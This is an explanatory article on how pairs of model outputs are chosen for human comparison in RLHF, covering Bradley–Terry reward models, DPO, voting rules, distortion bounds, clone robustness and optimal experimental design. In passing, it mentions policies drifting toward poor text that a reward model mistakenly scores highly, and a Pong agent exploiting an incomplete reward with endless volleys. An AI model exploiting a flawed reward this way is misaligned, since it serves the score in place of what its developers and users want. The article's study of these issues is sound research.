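# Choosing Which Model Outputs People Compare: Methods from Voting, Statistics and Tournaments in Learning from Human Feedback

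## How do human comparisons train a model, and who decides what is compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. After thousands of such judgments, developers can fit a statistical model that predicts which outputs people will prefer, then train the system to produce more of those. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a clear explanation, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either.

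*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with large neural networks. The systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

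Every judgment takes somebody's time, so developers can pay for only a small share of the possible comparisons. Most developers let software pick the two outputs at random. The alternatives come from older fields: the theory of voting, the statistical design of experiments, active learning (in which a learning system selects which examples are labelled), tournaments, and the mathematics of sequential choice.

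### One prompt, start to finish

A user might ask a language model for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career, a request close to a sample prompt that Ouyang and colleagues published. The model has already learned to predict text from a huge corpus, and developers have then fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. RLHF researchers call this model the policy, meaning a rule that produces outputs for prompts with certain probabilities. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, sixteen runs on the career prompt give sixteen different lists, which make up the candidate pool.

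Software shows two of the sixteen outputs to a labeler, who works from written instructions. She picks the second. Her choice is stored as a database row containing the prompt, the two outputs and the winner, and each such row is one label. Some interfaces also let her mark a tie or say how much better the winner is, but developers mostly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

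Next comes the reward model, a second network, usually built from the same language model, which gives each output a single number as its score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, it sets the chance that a person prefers $y$ to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

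where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to the score of every output for the career prompt would leave all the predictions as they were. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

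over all labels, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Some values, with natural logarithms:

| Score difference | Chance that the higher-scored output wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the other result. If the model had given the winner a 73% chance, the change is proportional to 0.27. If it had given the winner 98%, the change is proportional to only 0.02. A label that confirms a near-certain prediction therefore barely changes the scores, which is the simplest reason to care which pairs people see.

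The formula also underestimates human error when one output scores far higher than the other, because the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps either output's predicted chance of winning at 95%.

In the last step, the developers train the policy against the reward model. The policy generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. The developers also penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model, measuring the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce poor text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Developers can then sample new outputs from the improved policy, collect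 new labels and repeat the process.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the penalised training goal has a known optimum, so an output's score can be written in terms of the policy. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels within a pair. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives an ordinary supervised loss on the policy, and training on it makes winners more probable relative to losers.

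### What "collect preferences" leaves open

Descriptions of RLHF often pass over the collection of labels in a line. At least five decisions hide in it.

Somebody has to choose the prompts, the number of outputs in the candidate pool, and the model that produces them. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from users of an early version of the model, with at most 200 from each user, and had about 33,000 for the reward model. The usual advice for outputs is to use on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he updates online, calls the need for such data important but not well documented.

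Someone or something must also choose which pair of outputs to compare. Sixteen outputs make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 possible pairs, and a person usually judges one of them. With sixteen outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, there would be almost four million pairs to choose from. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by having labelers rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of nine implies 36 pairwise results, but they are not independent, because ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

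Collecting comparisons also means deciding how many people should judge each pair and whom to ask. A second opinion on an old pair takes as much work as a first opinion on a new one, and second opinions often differ. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers who judged the same sets of four outputs agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Stanford's *Inversion*, a textbook chapter on fairness in preference learning, warns that choosing questions only for the information they provide can leave minority groups with too few questions.

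The fifth decision is whether later pairs may depend on earlier answers. If they do, someone has to refit a model while the labelers wait, or at least between batches.

An LLM judge is a language model that supplies the label in place of a person. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, dates the spread of such synthetic data to the arrival of models of GPT-4's class, because earlier models were too unreliable to supervise others. According to the 2026 text of Lambert's textbook, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, while many new teams skip human labels and use AI feedback. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them. In his lecture slides, Lambert calls the picture mixed because academic studies find that synthetic preference data perform about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories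 guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Why the pair is usually random

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the common practice for language models as sampling several outputs for a prompt, from one to a few dozen, and picking two at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model the de facto standard and write that nobody has contested it since Christiano and colleagues adopted it.

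Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by how much their reward models disagreed, rather than at random. They fitted three reward models on different resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, and kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. They used random choice only as a comparison, in a set of experiments that removed one component at a time. In some tasks, their selection rule, which the paper calls "a crude approximation", performed worse than random choice.

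Similar later results help explain why random pairing is still used. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, uses random pairs by default. Picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger gave a modest gain, and random choice got most of the achievable performance without the extra computation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a small test in which six people each answered 100 questions about movement through a simulated maze. Each selection rule then got 15 of the answers to learn from. With everyone's answers pooled, random choice led to a score of 122.5 and the best of four active rules to 122.6. The other three scored between 103.6 and 106.9.

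None of these experiments involved text, and the maze test drew on a pool of only 600 questions. The paper's explanation for the near-tie is that careful choice helps when there are more questions to choose from. On the full dataset, which had a far larger pool, the best active rule consistently beat random choice. A language-model project with millions of candidate pairs seems closer to the full-dataset case.

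Convenience probably matters more than any of these numbers. Random pairs don't require an existing reward model, and developers can generate all of them before labeling starts. Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for each answer before choosing the next pair. In the maze study, the researchers had to collect answers in advance because they could not update their networks fast enough between questions. According to Lambert, commercial vendors deliver labels in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks. On that schedule, developers can't adapt their choice of pairs after every answer, but they can adapt it between batches.

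Other fields offer alternatives to drawing comparisons at random. Voting theorists treat labels as ballots and study which comparisons to make and how to count the results, for instance by Borda or Copeland scores. Statisticians choose a set of comparisons whose answers should estimate the reward model's parameters as precisely as possible, as measured by Fisher information. Tournament organisers pair contestants with similar running scores, so that few games have a predictable winner. Bandit theorists study a learner that picks two options per round, sees only which one wins, and has to divide its attempts between unfamiliar options and ones that have done well so far.

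### Better for what?

These proposals do not all aim at the same thing, and a rule can do well by one measure while proving little by another.

The narrowest goal is to rank a fixed set of outputs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulate 100 items, each with a hidden true value, and measure how closely the estimated values correlate with the true ones for those items alone. They acknowledge that a reward model for a language model has to generalize to every token of the text, and that ranking the annotated items well doesn't by itself ensure this.

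A reward model that generalises must score outputs that no person has compared, and this changes which pairs are worth labelling. Scheid and colleagues consider two excellent outputs that lie close together in the reward model's internal representation. Comparing them reveals little about the model's parameters, although the comparison would be needed to rank the whole set exactly. They judge a selection rule by its simple regret. After all the labels are collected, the fitted model chooses an output for each prompt, and the simple regret is the largest amount, across prompts, by which the chosen output's true score falls short of the best available. They do not measure how often the model finds the single best output, because the top two may differ too little to matter. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) likewise judges a reward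 model by the policy that always chooses the option the model scores highest.

Most developers ultimately want a better policy, and a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is an imperfect guide to that. Lambert's *Lecture 8* calls this problem objective mismatch, meaning that developers train the reward model to classify preferences correctly but then use it for something else. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. On the game of Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. As the policy changed, it had reached situations that the early labels did not cover.

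The best pair to compare for the career prompt depends on what the comparison is for. Somebody who wants to rank the sixteen lists should have a person compare two that are hard to tell apart. For training a reward model, comparing a list of practical steps with a list of consolations may be more useful, since the answer could also apply to other prompts. A developer halfway through training the policy might want neither pair, because the current policy no longer writes lists like those sixteen.

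## When people disagree, does the choice of pairs change the result?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each output one score, as if all labelers had the same preferences and disagreed only by mistake. When labelers want different things from an answer, fitting the model amounts to counting their votes, and the result depends on which pairs they compare.

Consider three answers to the career prompt. A lists practical steps, C lists consolations, and B mixes the two. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and everyone labels according to their own ranking. Each row below gives the share of people who prefer that answer to each of the others.

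| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

An output's Borda score is its average chance of beating the others. Here that is half the sum in the last column, so B comes first. The Copeland score is the number of other outputs that an output beats by majority, which is two for A, one for B and none for C. Because A beats every other output by majority, it is also called the Condorcet winner. The Borda and Copeland scores put different outputs first because B's unanimous win over C adds a lot to its Borda score but counts the same as any other majority win in its Copeland score.

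It isn't obvious which output should win. Most people prefer A to B, but 40% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, describes the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable outputs. It also reports the classic complaint that the rule gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

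Some populations have no Condorcet winner. Suppose the first group shrinks from 60% to 35% of the population, and the 25% who leave it rank C over A over B, perhaps because they want either sympathy or a plan and dislike a mixture. Now 60% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but together the rankings form a majority cycle, so whichever output a developer picks, a majority would prefer another.

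A von Neumann winner, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, is a lottery over outputs that wins at least half the time against any output. It exists even when preferences form a cycle. For this cycle, the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Against A, it wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 50% of the time, counting A against itself as half a win. It also wins 50% of the time against B and against C. Where a Condorcet winner exists, as in the original example, the lottery always picks that output.

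It is unclear how often real labelers produce cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theorem by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of labelers grows. Any theorem of that kind depends on an assumption about how preferences are distributed, so it can't replace counting cycles in actual data.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

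RLHF contains a voting rule, although developers seldom describe it as one. To see which rule it is, assume plenty of labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for each output. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer output $i$ to output $j$, $w_{ij}$ the share of all labels that go to that pair, and $r_i$ the score of output $i$. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$-\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\big[P_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+P_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big]$$

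At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives one equation for each output $i$:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

The left side is the share of all labels that the fitted model predicts output $i$ will win, and the right side is the share it actually won. When labelers see every pair equally often, the weights cancel and the right side becomes the sum from the table, so each output's predicted wins must add up to its Borda total.

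We still have to show that a bigger total means a higher fitted score. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary contest between output $i$ and itself, turns the left side into the sum of $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ over all outputs $j$. This sum is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every output, so the output with the higher Borda score must have the higher fitted score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

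Solving the three equations for the example, with C's score set to zero, gives scores of 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. More labels wouldn't help, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages in the table. The fit matches only the total wins. For B, it predicts 0.58 wins against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the required 1.4.

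When developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, they change the rule that ranks the outputs. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this before fitting, treating the minority's answers as noise, and that the fit then ranks outputs by Copeland score. In the example, discarding the minority's answers moves A from second place to first.

### Asking about some pairs more often

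The Borda result holds only when pairs are sampled evenly. A selection rule samples them unevenly by design, so the weights $w_{ij}$ stay in the equations. The table gives the fitted scores for the same population under four ways of dividing the labels among the pairs, again with C's score fixed at zero.

| Labels for A–B : A–C : B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.24 | 1.55 | B |
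| 2 : 1 : 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | tie |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 1.55 | 1.24 | A |
| 10 : 10 : 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | A |

When all pairs have equal weight, B leads A by about 0.31. When people are asked about A–B ten times as often as the other pairs, A leads B by about 0.31. People's preferences are the same in both rows, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change either result. Asking about A–B more often gives more weight to the 60:40 majority for A and less to the pairs that showed B's broad appeal.

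The order reverses at a ratio of just over two to one, so the ratio need not be as extreme as ten to one. Sensible selection rules push in that direction. Using the scores fitted to evenly sampled pairs, a rule that picks the smallest difference in score would choose A–B, since the other two differences are more than 1.2. Tournament pairing would also match A with B, because they are the two leaders. The last row shows a rule that avoids pairs with predictable results. It rarely selects B–C, where everyone agrees, and so loses most of the evidence in B's favour. Once B–C comes up less than a third as often as the other pairs, A is ahead. A rule that concentrated on B–C would have helped B, so careful selection has no general tendency to favour majority winners.

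Training the policy magnifies the difference. Under the relation behind DPO, the ideal policy scales each output's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty's weight. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The trained policy would write B about 21 times as often as A after even sampling, but A about 23 times as often as B after the ten-to-one sampling.

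The choice of pairs would not change the result if one Bradley–Terry model had generated all the labels. The true scores would then match the observed win rate on each pair separately, so the equations would hold whatever the weights, and selection would affect only how quickly the estimates settle. The usual argument for choosing pairs carefully, that it gives the same result with fewer labels, relies on this assumption. When people disagree about what a good answer is, a selection rule can change the result as well as the number of labels needed.

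### How much can users lose?

Labels don't record how much people care, which determines whether it is bad for B to lose. The 60% might see A as barely better than B while the 40% find A useless. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much damage this missing information can do. They assume each person assigns every output a utility between 0 and 1. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. With a distortion of 1, users lose nothing, and with a distortion of 4, they may get a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

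In their model, each person labels by their own Bradley–Terry rule, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably labels follow utility. More reliable labelers make the problem worse. People who sometimes err do so more often when the two outputs are nearly equal to them, so their error rate shows how much they care, whereas labels from someone who never errs show only which output they prefer.

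Some loss is unavoidable, as a small population built on their proof shows. Let $\beta$ be 5. About 5% of people value one special output at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95% value the special output at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. The strong preference of the few and the faint preference of the many then cancel, and every pair splits 50:50. The special output is worth about 2.5 times as much to the average person as any other, yet the labels are coin flips on every pair and no method can find it. When each person gives only one label and there are many outputs, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

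$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

RLHF amounts to the Borda rule when nothing keeps the policy near its starting model. They prove that the rule's distortion is at most the square of this number and that, for large $\beta$, it can be at least about $\beta$, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

| $\beta$ | Chance of preferring an output worth 1 to an output worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
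|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, reaches the lowest possible distortion. It uses the win rates of pairs instead of scores. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce an output, and the policy whose output people prefer wins. The method looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For a single prompt, with no penalty for drift, that policy is the von Neumann winner. For a real language model, developers approximate it through self-play, training the policy against its own earlier versions.

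The proof of the guarantee starts from the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn this win rate into a statement about utilities by enclosing the logistic curve between two straight lines. The gap between the lines produces the factor given above. Their proof for Borda needs the same conversion twice, once to compare the Borda winner with the average sampled output and once to compare it with the best output, so the factor is squared.

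Nash learning uses the win rate within each pair, so its guarantee holds however developers sample the pairs, as long as every pair comes up sometimes. People prefer A to B 60% of the time whether labelers see that pair a thousand times or ten thousand, so all four rows of the earlier table lead to A. If some outputs rarely appear, the method needs more labels overall, because a win rate estimated from few labels is inaccurate. Gölz and colleagues set aside the problem of generalising from one prompt to another. A neural network that has to predict win rates for unseen pairs will probably do better on pairs like those in its training data, so the sampling would still matter.

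In RLHF, the choice of pairs can have disastrous results when there is also a limit on how far the policy can drift from the starting model. A small version of their construction has three outputs, D, E and F, with $\beta$ again at 5. 95% of people value F at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, and the other 5% value E at 1 and the rest at 0. On average D is worth 0.19 and E is worth 0.05, and in a direct comparison D beats E 69% of the time. But D beats F in only 4.2% of labels, while E beats F in 5.6%, because the 5% strongly prefer E. If F appears in the comparisons more than about thirty times as often as D or E, the fit gives E a higher score than D. This would do no harm if the policy could produce F, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes F and the limit on drift keeps F rare, the policy ends up producing E instead of D.

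The loss in this construction grows exponentially as $\beta$ increases and the minority becomes suitably smaller. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given $\beta$ when the two members of a pair depend on each other. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. It deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that such sampling could distort the ranking, but they don't show that it has.

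Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take a much milder view of RLHF in their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse RLHF with a cap on the rewards, and trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of outputs in the comparisons and the distribution the starting model produces. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta$ times $B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. When the distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. In their summary for general readers, they call the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

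The two papers are consistent, because the D, E and F example needs a large mismatch, in which F dominates the comparisons but the model almost never writes it, and the 2025 paper had left the matched case open. For someone choosing pairs, the reply is reassuring mainly about the standard practice of drawing two outputs at random from the starting model, which makes the distributions match exactly. A selection rule that shows one output ten times as often as the model writes it raises $B$ to at least 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), which seems tolerable on its own. But most selection rules also choose the second output based on the first, and this is the kind of dependence that leads to the unbounded result.

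These results are all worst cases over hypothetical populations, and neither paper shows that real users disagree in these patterns. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) provide a little evidence from real ratings in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, which extends the guarantee of Nash learning to a policy that can answer different groups of users differently, even where the groups overlap. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person from those ratings, and measured average utility on ratings they had held back. In the worst-off group, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 and the new method 1.08. Both are far smaller than the exponential distortions in the proofs, but four coffees are very different from a language model's outputs.

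Brodkey and colleagues also calculate how much pair selection can reduce the number of labels needed without changing the winner. They compare uniformly random pairs with a rule that draws one output from the current policy and the other at random from the rest. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with $m(m-1)/2$ under random pairing and with $m-1$ under the rule, where $m$ is the number of outputs. For the sixteen answers to the career prompt, those factors are 120 and 15. Both factors come from upper bounds, so the actual reduction could be smaller than eightfold. The method has the same target under both ways of sampling, which is not guaranteed for RLHF's fitted scores when people disagree.

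Another option is to ask each person for two comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, this is enough to identify the types of people in a population and the proportion of each. One comparison per person can never reveal this. Developers could then choose any definition of a good outcome, including one that protects minorities. But the rule that combines the labels has to take into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda and Nash learning do no better in the worst case with several labels per person than with one.

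### Near-duplicate outputs

An output's Borda score also depends on which other outputs are in the pool. With one copy of A, B leads by 1.4 to 1.2. Suppose the starting model often suggests practical steps and writes A four times, with slightly different wording. Labelers are indifferent between the copies, so each copy has a 50% chance against each of the others. Each A now has 3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7 wins, while B has 4 × 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.6. With three copies, A and B would tie. Extra copies of C would help B instead, because everyone prefers B to C but only 60% prefer A to C.

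Voting theorists call such copies clones, and since the 1980s they have held that a good rule should give the same result when a clone is added. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply this requirement to scores. They measure how alike two outputs are by the distance between them in some numerical representation of the text, such as an embedding. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an output very close to an existing one gives the two nearly the same score and leaves the other scores nearly unchanged. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet this requirement. This matters more for language models than for elections, because a model sampled sixteen times tends to repeat a few answers.

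Their remedy is to weight each output by the chance that it is the nearest candidate to a point picked at random from the space of all possible outputs. Four nearly identical versions of A share the region of points that would be nearest to a single A, so each gets about a quarter of the weight that a single A would have. In the loss, each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two outputs' weights. If A, B and C have regions of equal size, B is ahead again, as it was with one copy of each.

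The guarantee requires that people judge nearly identical outputs in nearly the same way. If they do, adding an output changes the scores by as little as one likes, provided it is close enough to an existing output. Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers that language models wrote to a single prompt, with language models as the judges. They made two sets of labels, one with extra clones, and fitted neural networks to both. The clones shifted the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. This result is consistent with the proof, but a test with one prompt and simulated judges provides only limited evidence of how the method would work in practice.

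Whoever picks the representation decides what counts as a near-duplicate. Two lists with almost the same words might differ in one piece of bad advice, and an embedding that places them close together would make them share a weight. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in general, the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of defining when outputs are close. They add that Nash learning does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. Exact copies don't change the von Neumann winner, but an approximate copy can, however close it is.

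The weights can also be used to sample outputs for comparison. If software drew each output with a probability equal to its weight, the unweighted loss would on average be proportional to the weighted one, apart from a term that Procaccia and colleagues add to keep the scores from growing too large. Developers could therefore deal with clones before paying for any labels, by showing people fewer of the repeated answers. But the sampling would then no longer match the model's own distribution of outputs, and in the analysis by Oko and colleagues that match protects RLHF. If a model writes A four times as often as B, no sampling scheme can both match that distribution and correct for the extra copies of A, so the choice depends on whether four copies of an answer should count as four candidates.

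### Where an election is a poor guide

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how social choice and RLHF differ. It treats a prompt together with one output as a single option, since the reward model must eventually score any such combination.

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed and finite list | Samples from an infinite space of prompts and outputs |
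| Voters | A fixed electorate, often assumed to rank every option | Labelers who may not represent the public, each comparing a few options |
| Result | A winner or a shortlist | A score for any option, including options nobody has seen |
| Test | Whether the rule satisfies stated principles, or how much utility it loses | How well the scores or the resulting policy do on new prompts and outputs |

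The first row undermines the idea of a Borda winner. An output's Borda score is an average over its opponents. In an election those opponents are known, but here a model writes them, and, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes in restating Dai and Fleisig's argument, that model changes as labels come in. Suppose that after a round of training the policy stops writing consolations, so C drops out of the pool. In the next round of labels, A beats B by 60 to 40. The developers would see the public's favourite change from B to A, even though only the model had changed.

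Some voting principles can be adapted to learning from human feedback. Dai and Fleisig rewrite unanimity (if everyone prefers one option to another, so should the rule) and the requirement that a Condorcet winner wins, so that both apply to scores on unseen outputs and ignore very small preferences. Their Condorcet condition averages the strength of people's preferences, whereas the classical one counts how many people prefer each option, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. They see no clear way to adapt the rule that an option ranked first by a majority must win, and they think strategic voting matters less when there are so many options and the result is a scoring function.

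Unanimity seems a minimal requirement: if every labeler prefers one output to another, the model should score the preferred output higher. A Bradley–Terry fit meets this requirement when each output has its own free score, but a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features can rank two outputs in the opposite order from every labeler, for some sets of outputs and some populations. This can happen when most comparisons concern some other difference between outputs, because the parameters that best fit those comparisons may misrank the unanimous pair. The number of comparisons of each kind therefore affects scores well beyond the outputs that people compared.

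## Which comparisons reveal most about a reward model?

A reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so a developer with a fixed label budget can look for the comparisons that best help estimate those parameters precisely. Statisticians call this kind of problem the design of experiments. Much of the theory rests on a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960.

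Applied to human feedback, the theory assumes that one Bradley–Terry model generates everybody's labels, so the choice of pairs affects only how fast the estimates settle. The theory also needs a simple reward model. Suppose software turns a prompt and an output into a list of $d$ numbers, called features and written $\psi(x,y)$, and the score is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $\theta$. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking the features from a trained language model with its last layer removed, which leaves only the final weights to learn. When a labeler compares two outputs, only the difference between their features counts:

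$$z=\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y'),\qquad p=P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$$

### What one label can tell about the weights

Let $Y$ be 1 if the first output wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the answer is $Y\log p+(1-Y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the weights works out to $(Y-p)\,z$. If this slope is close to zero, the answer would have been about as probable under slightly different weights, so it can't help to choose between them. Fisher information is the average of the slope multiplied by its own transpose. Since the average of $(Y-p)^2$ is the variance of a coin with bias $p$, one label is worth

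$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The contributions of separate labels add up to a $d\times d$ matrix $M$. With enough labels, the inverse of $M$ approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when either output is equally likely to win. It falls to 0.018 when one of them wins 98.2% of the time, so a label on the even comparison gives about fourteen times as much information if the feature differences are the same. The factor $zz^\top$ depends on the size and direction of the difference between the two outputs' features. Near-duplicates have a $z$ near zero, so comparing them reveals little even when either is equally likely to win.

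These factors often conflict. Suppose the reward has a single feature whose true weight is 1, so the feature difference between two outputs equals their score difference.

| Feature difference | Chance that the better output wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

When a reward model has only one feature, the most informative pair is one where the better output wins 92% of the time. A tie, where each output wins half the time, means that the outputs have the same value of that feature. With several features, outputs can differ a great deal and still tie, for instance when one list is more practical and the other is warmer. Such a pair is informative because the outputs differ and the result is uncertain. Ties reveal how people trade practicality against warmth,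 but not the overall size of the weights, which determines how strongly the reward influences the policy during training.

### Ten labels and two features

Let the two features be practicality and warmth. Pair $a$ differs by one unit of practicality, pair $b$ differs by one unit of warmth, and for the moment every contest is even. Each label on $a$ then adds 0.25 to the practicality entry of $M$, and each label on $b$ adds 0.25 to the warmth entry. Ten labels can go to the two pairs in different proportions:

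| Labels on $a$ : $b$ | Determinant of $M$ | Variance of the practicality weight | Variance of the warmth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 0 | 0.40 | unlimited |
| 9 : 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| 5 : 5 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A determinant of zero means that some combination of weights remains completely unknown. Moving one label from $a$ to $b$ fixes this and barely worsens the practicality estimate.

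A D-optimal design divides the labels among candidate pairs to maximize the determinant of $M$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of the predicted score difference across all candidate pairs, where the variance for each pair is $z^\top M^{-1}z$.

Suppose a third pair, $c$, has outputs that differ by one unit in both features. Under the 5 : 5 split, the variance of the prediction for $c$ is 1.6, twice that for $a$ or $b$. Giving each of the three pairs a third of the labels raises the determinant to 2.08. The variance is then 0.80 for all three pairs, which is half the previous value for $c$ and unchanged for $a$ and $b$.

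Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the division of labels with the largest determinant always has the smallest worst-case variance too, which equals the number of features divided by the total weight of the labels. In the example, that is 2 / (10 × 0.25) = 0.80. The theorem is useful because the determinant is much easier to optimise than a worst case over millions of pairs. With $d$ features, at least one optimal design uses no more than $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, however large the pool is. For two features, that limit is three.

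### Designs that need no answers

The example assumed that every contest was even. In practice, the value of a label depends on $p$, which depends on the weights that the labels are used to estimate. Scheid and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the feature lists and the weights have length at most 1. Score differences then lie between −2 and 2, and the better output never wins more than 88% of the time. Within those limits $p(1-p)$ varies by a factor of less than 2.4, so they leave it out. Their estimate of a label's value then depends only on the features, so software can compute the whole design before anyone labels anything. The drawback is that this method does not select for close contests.

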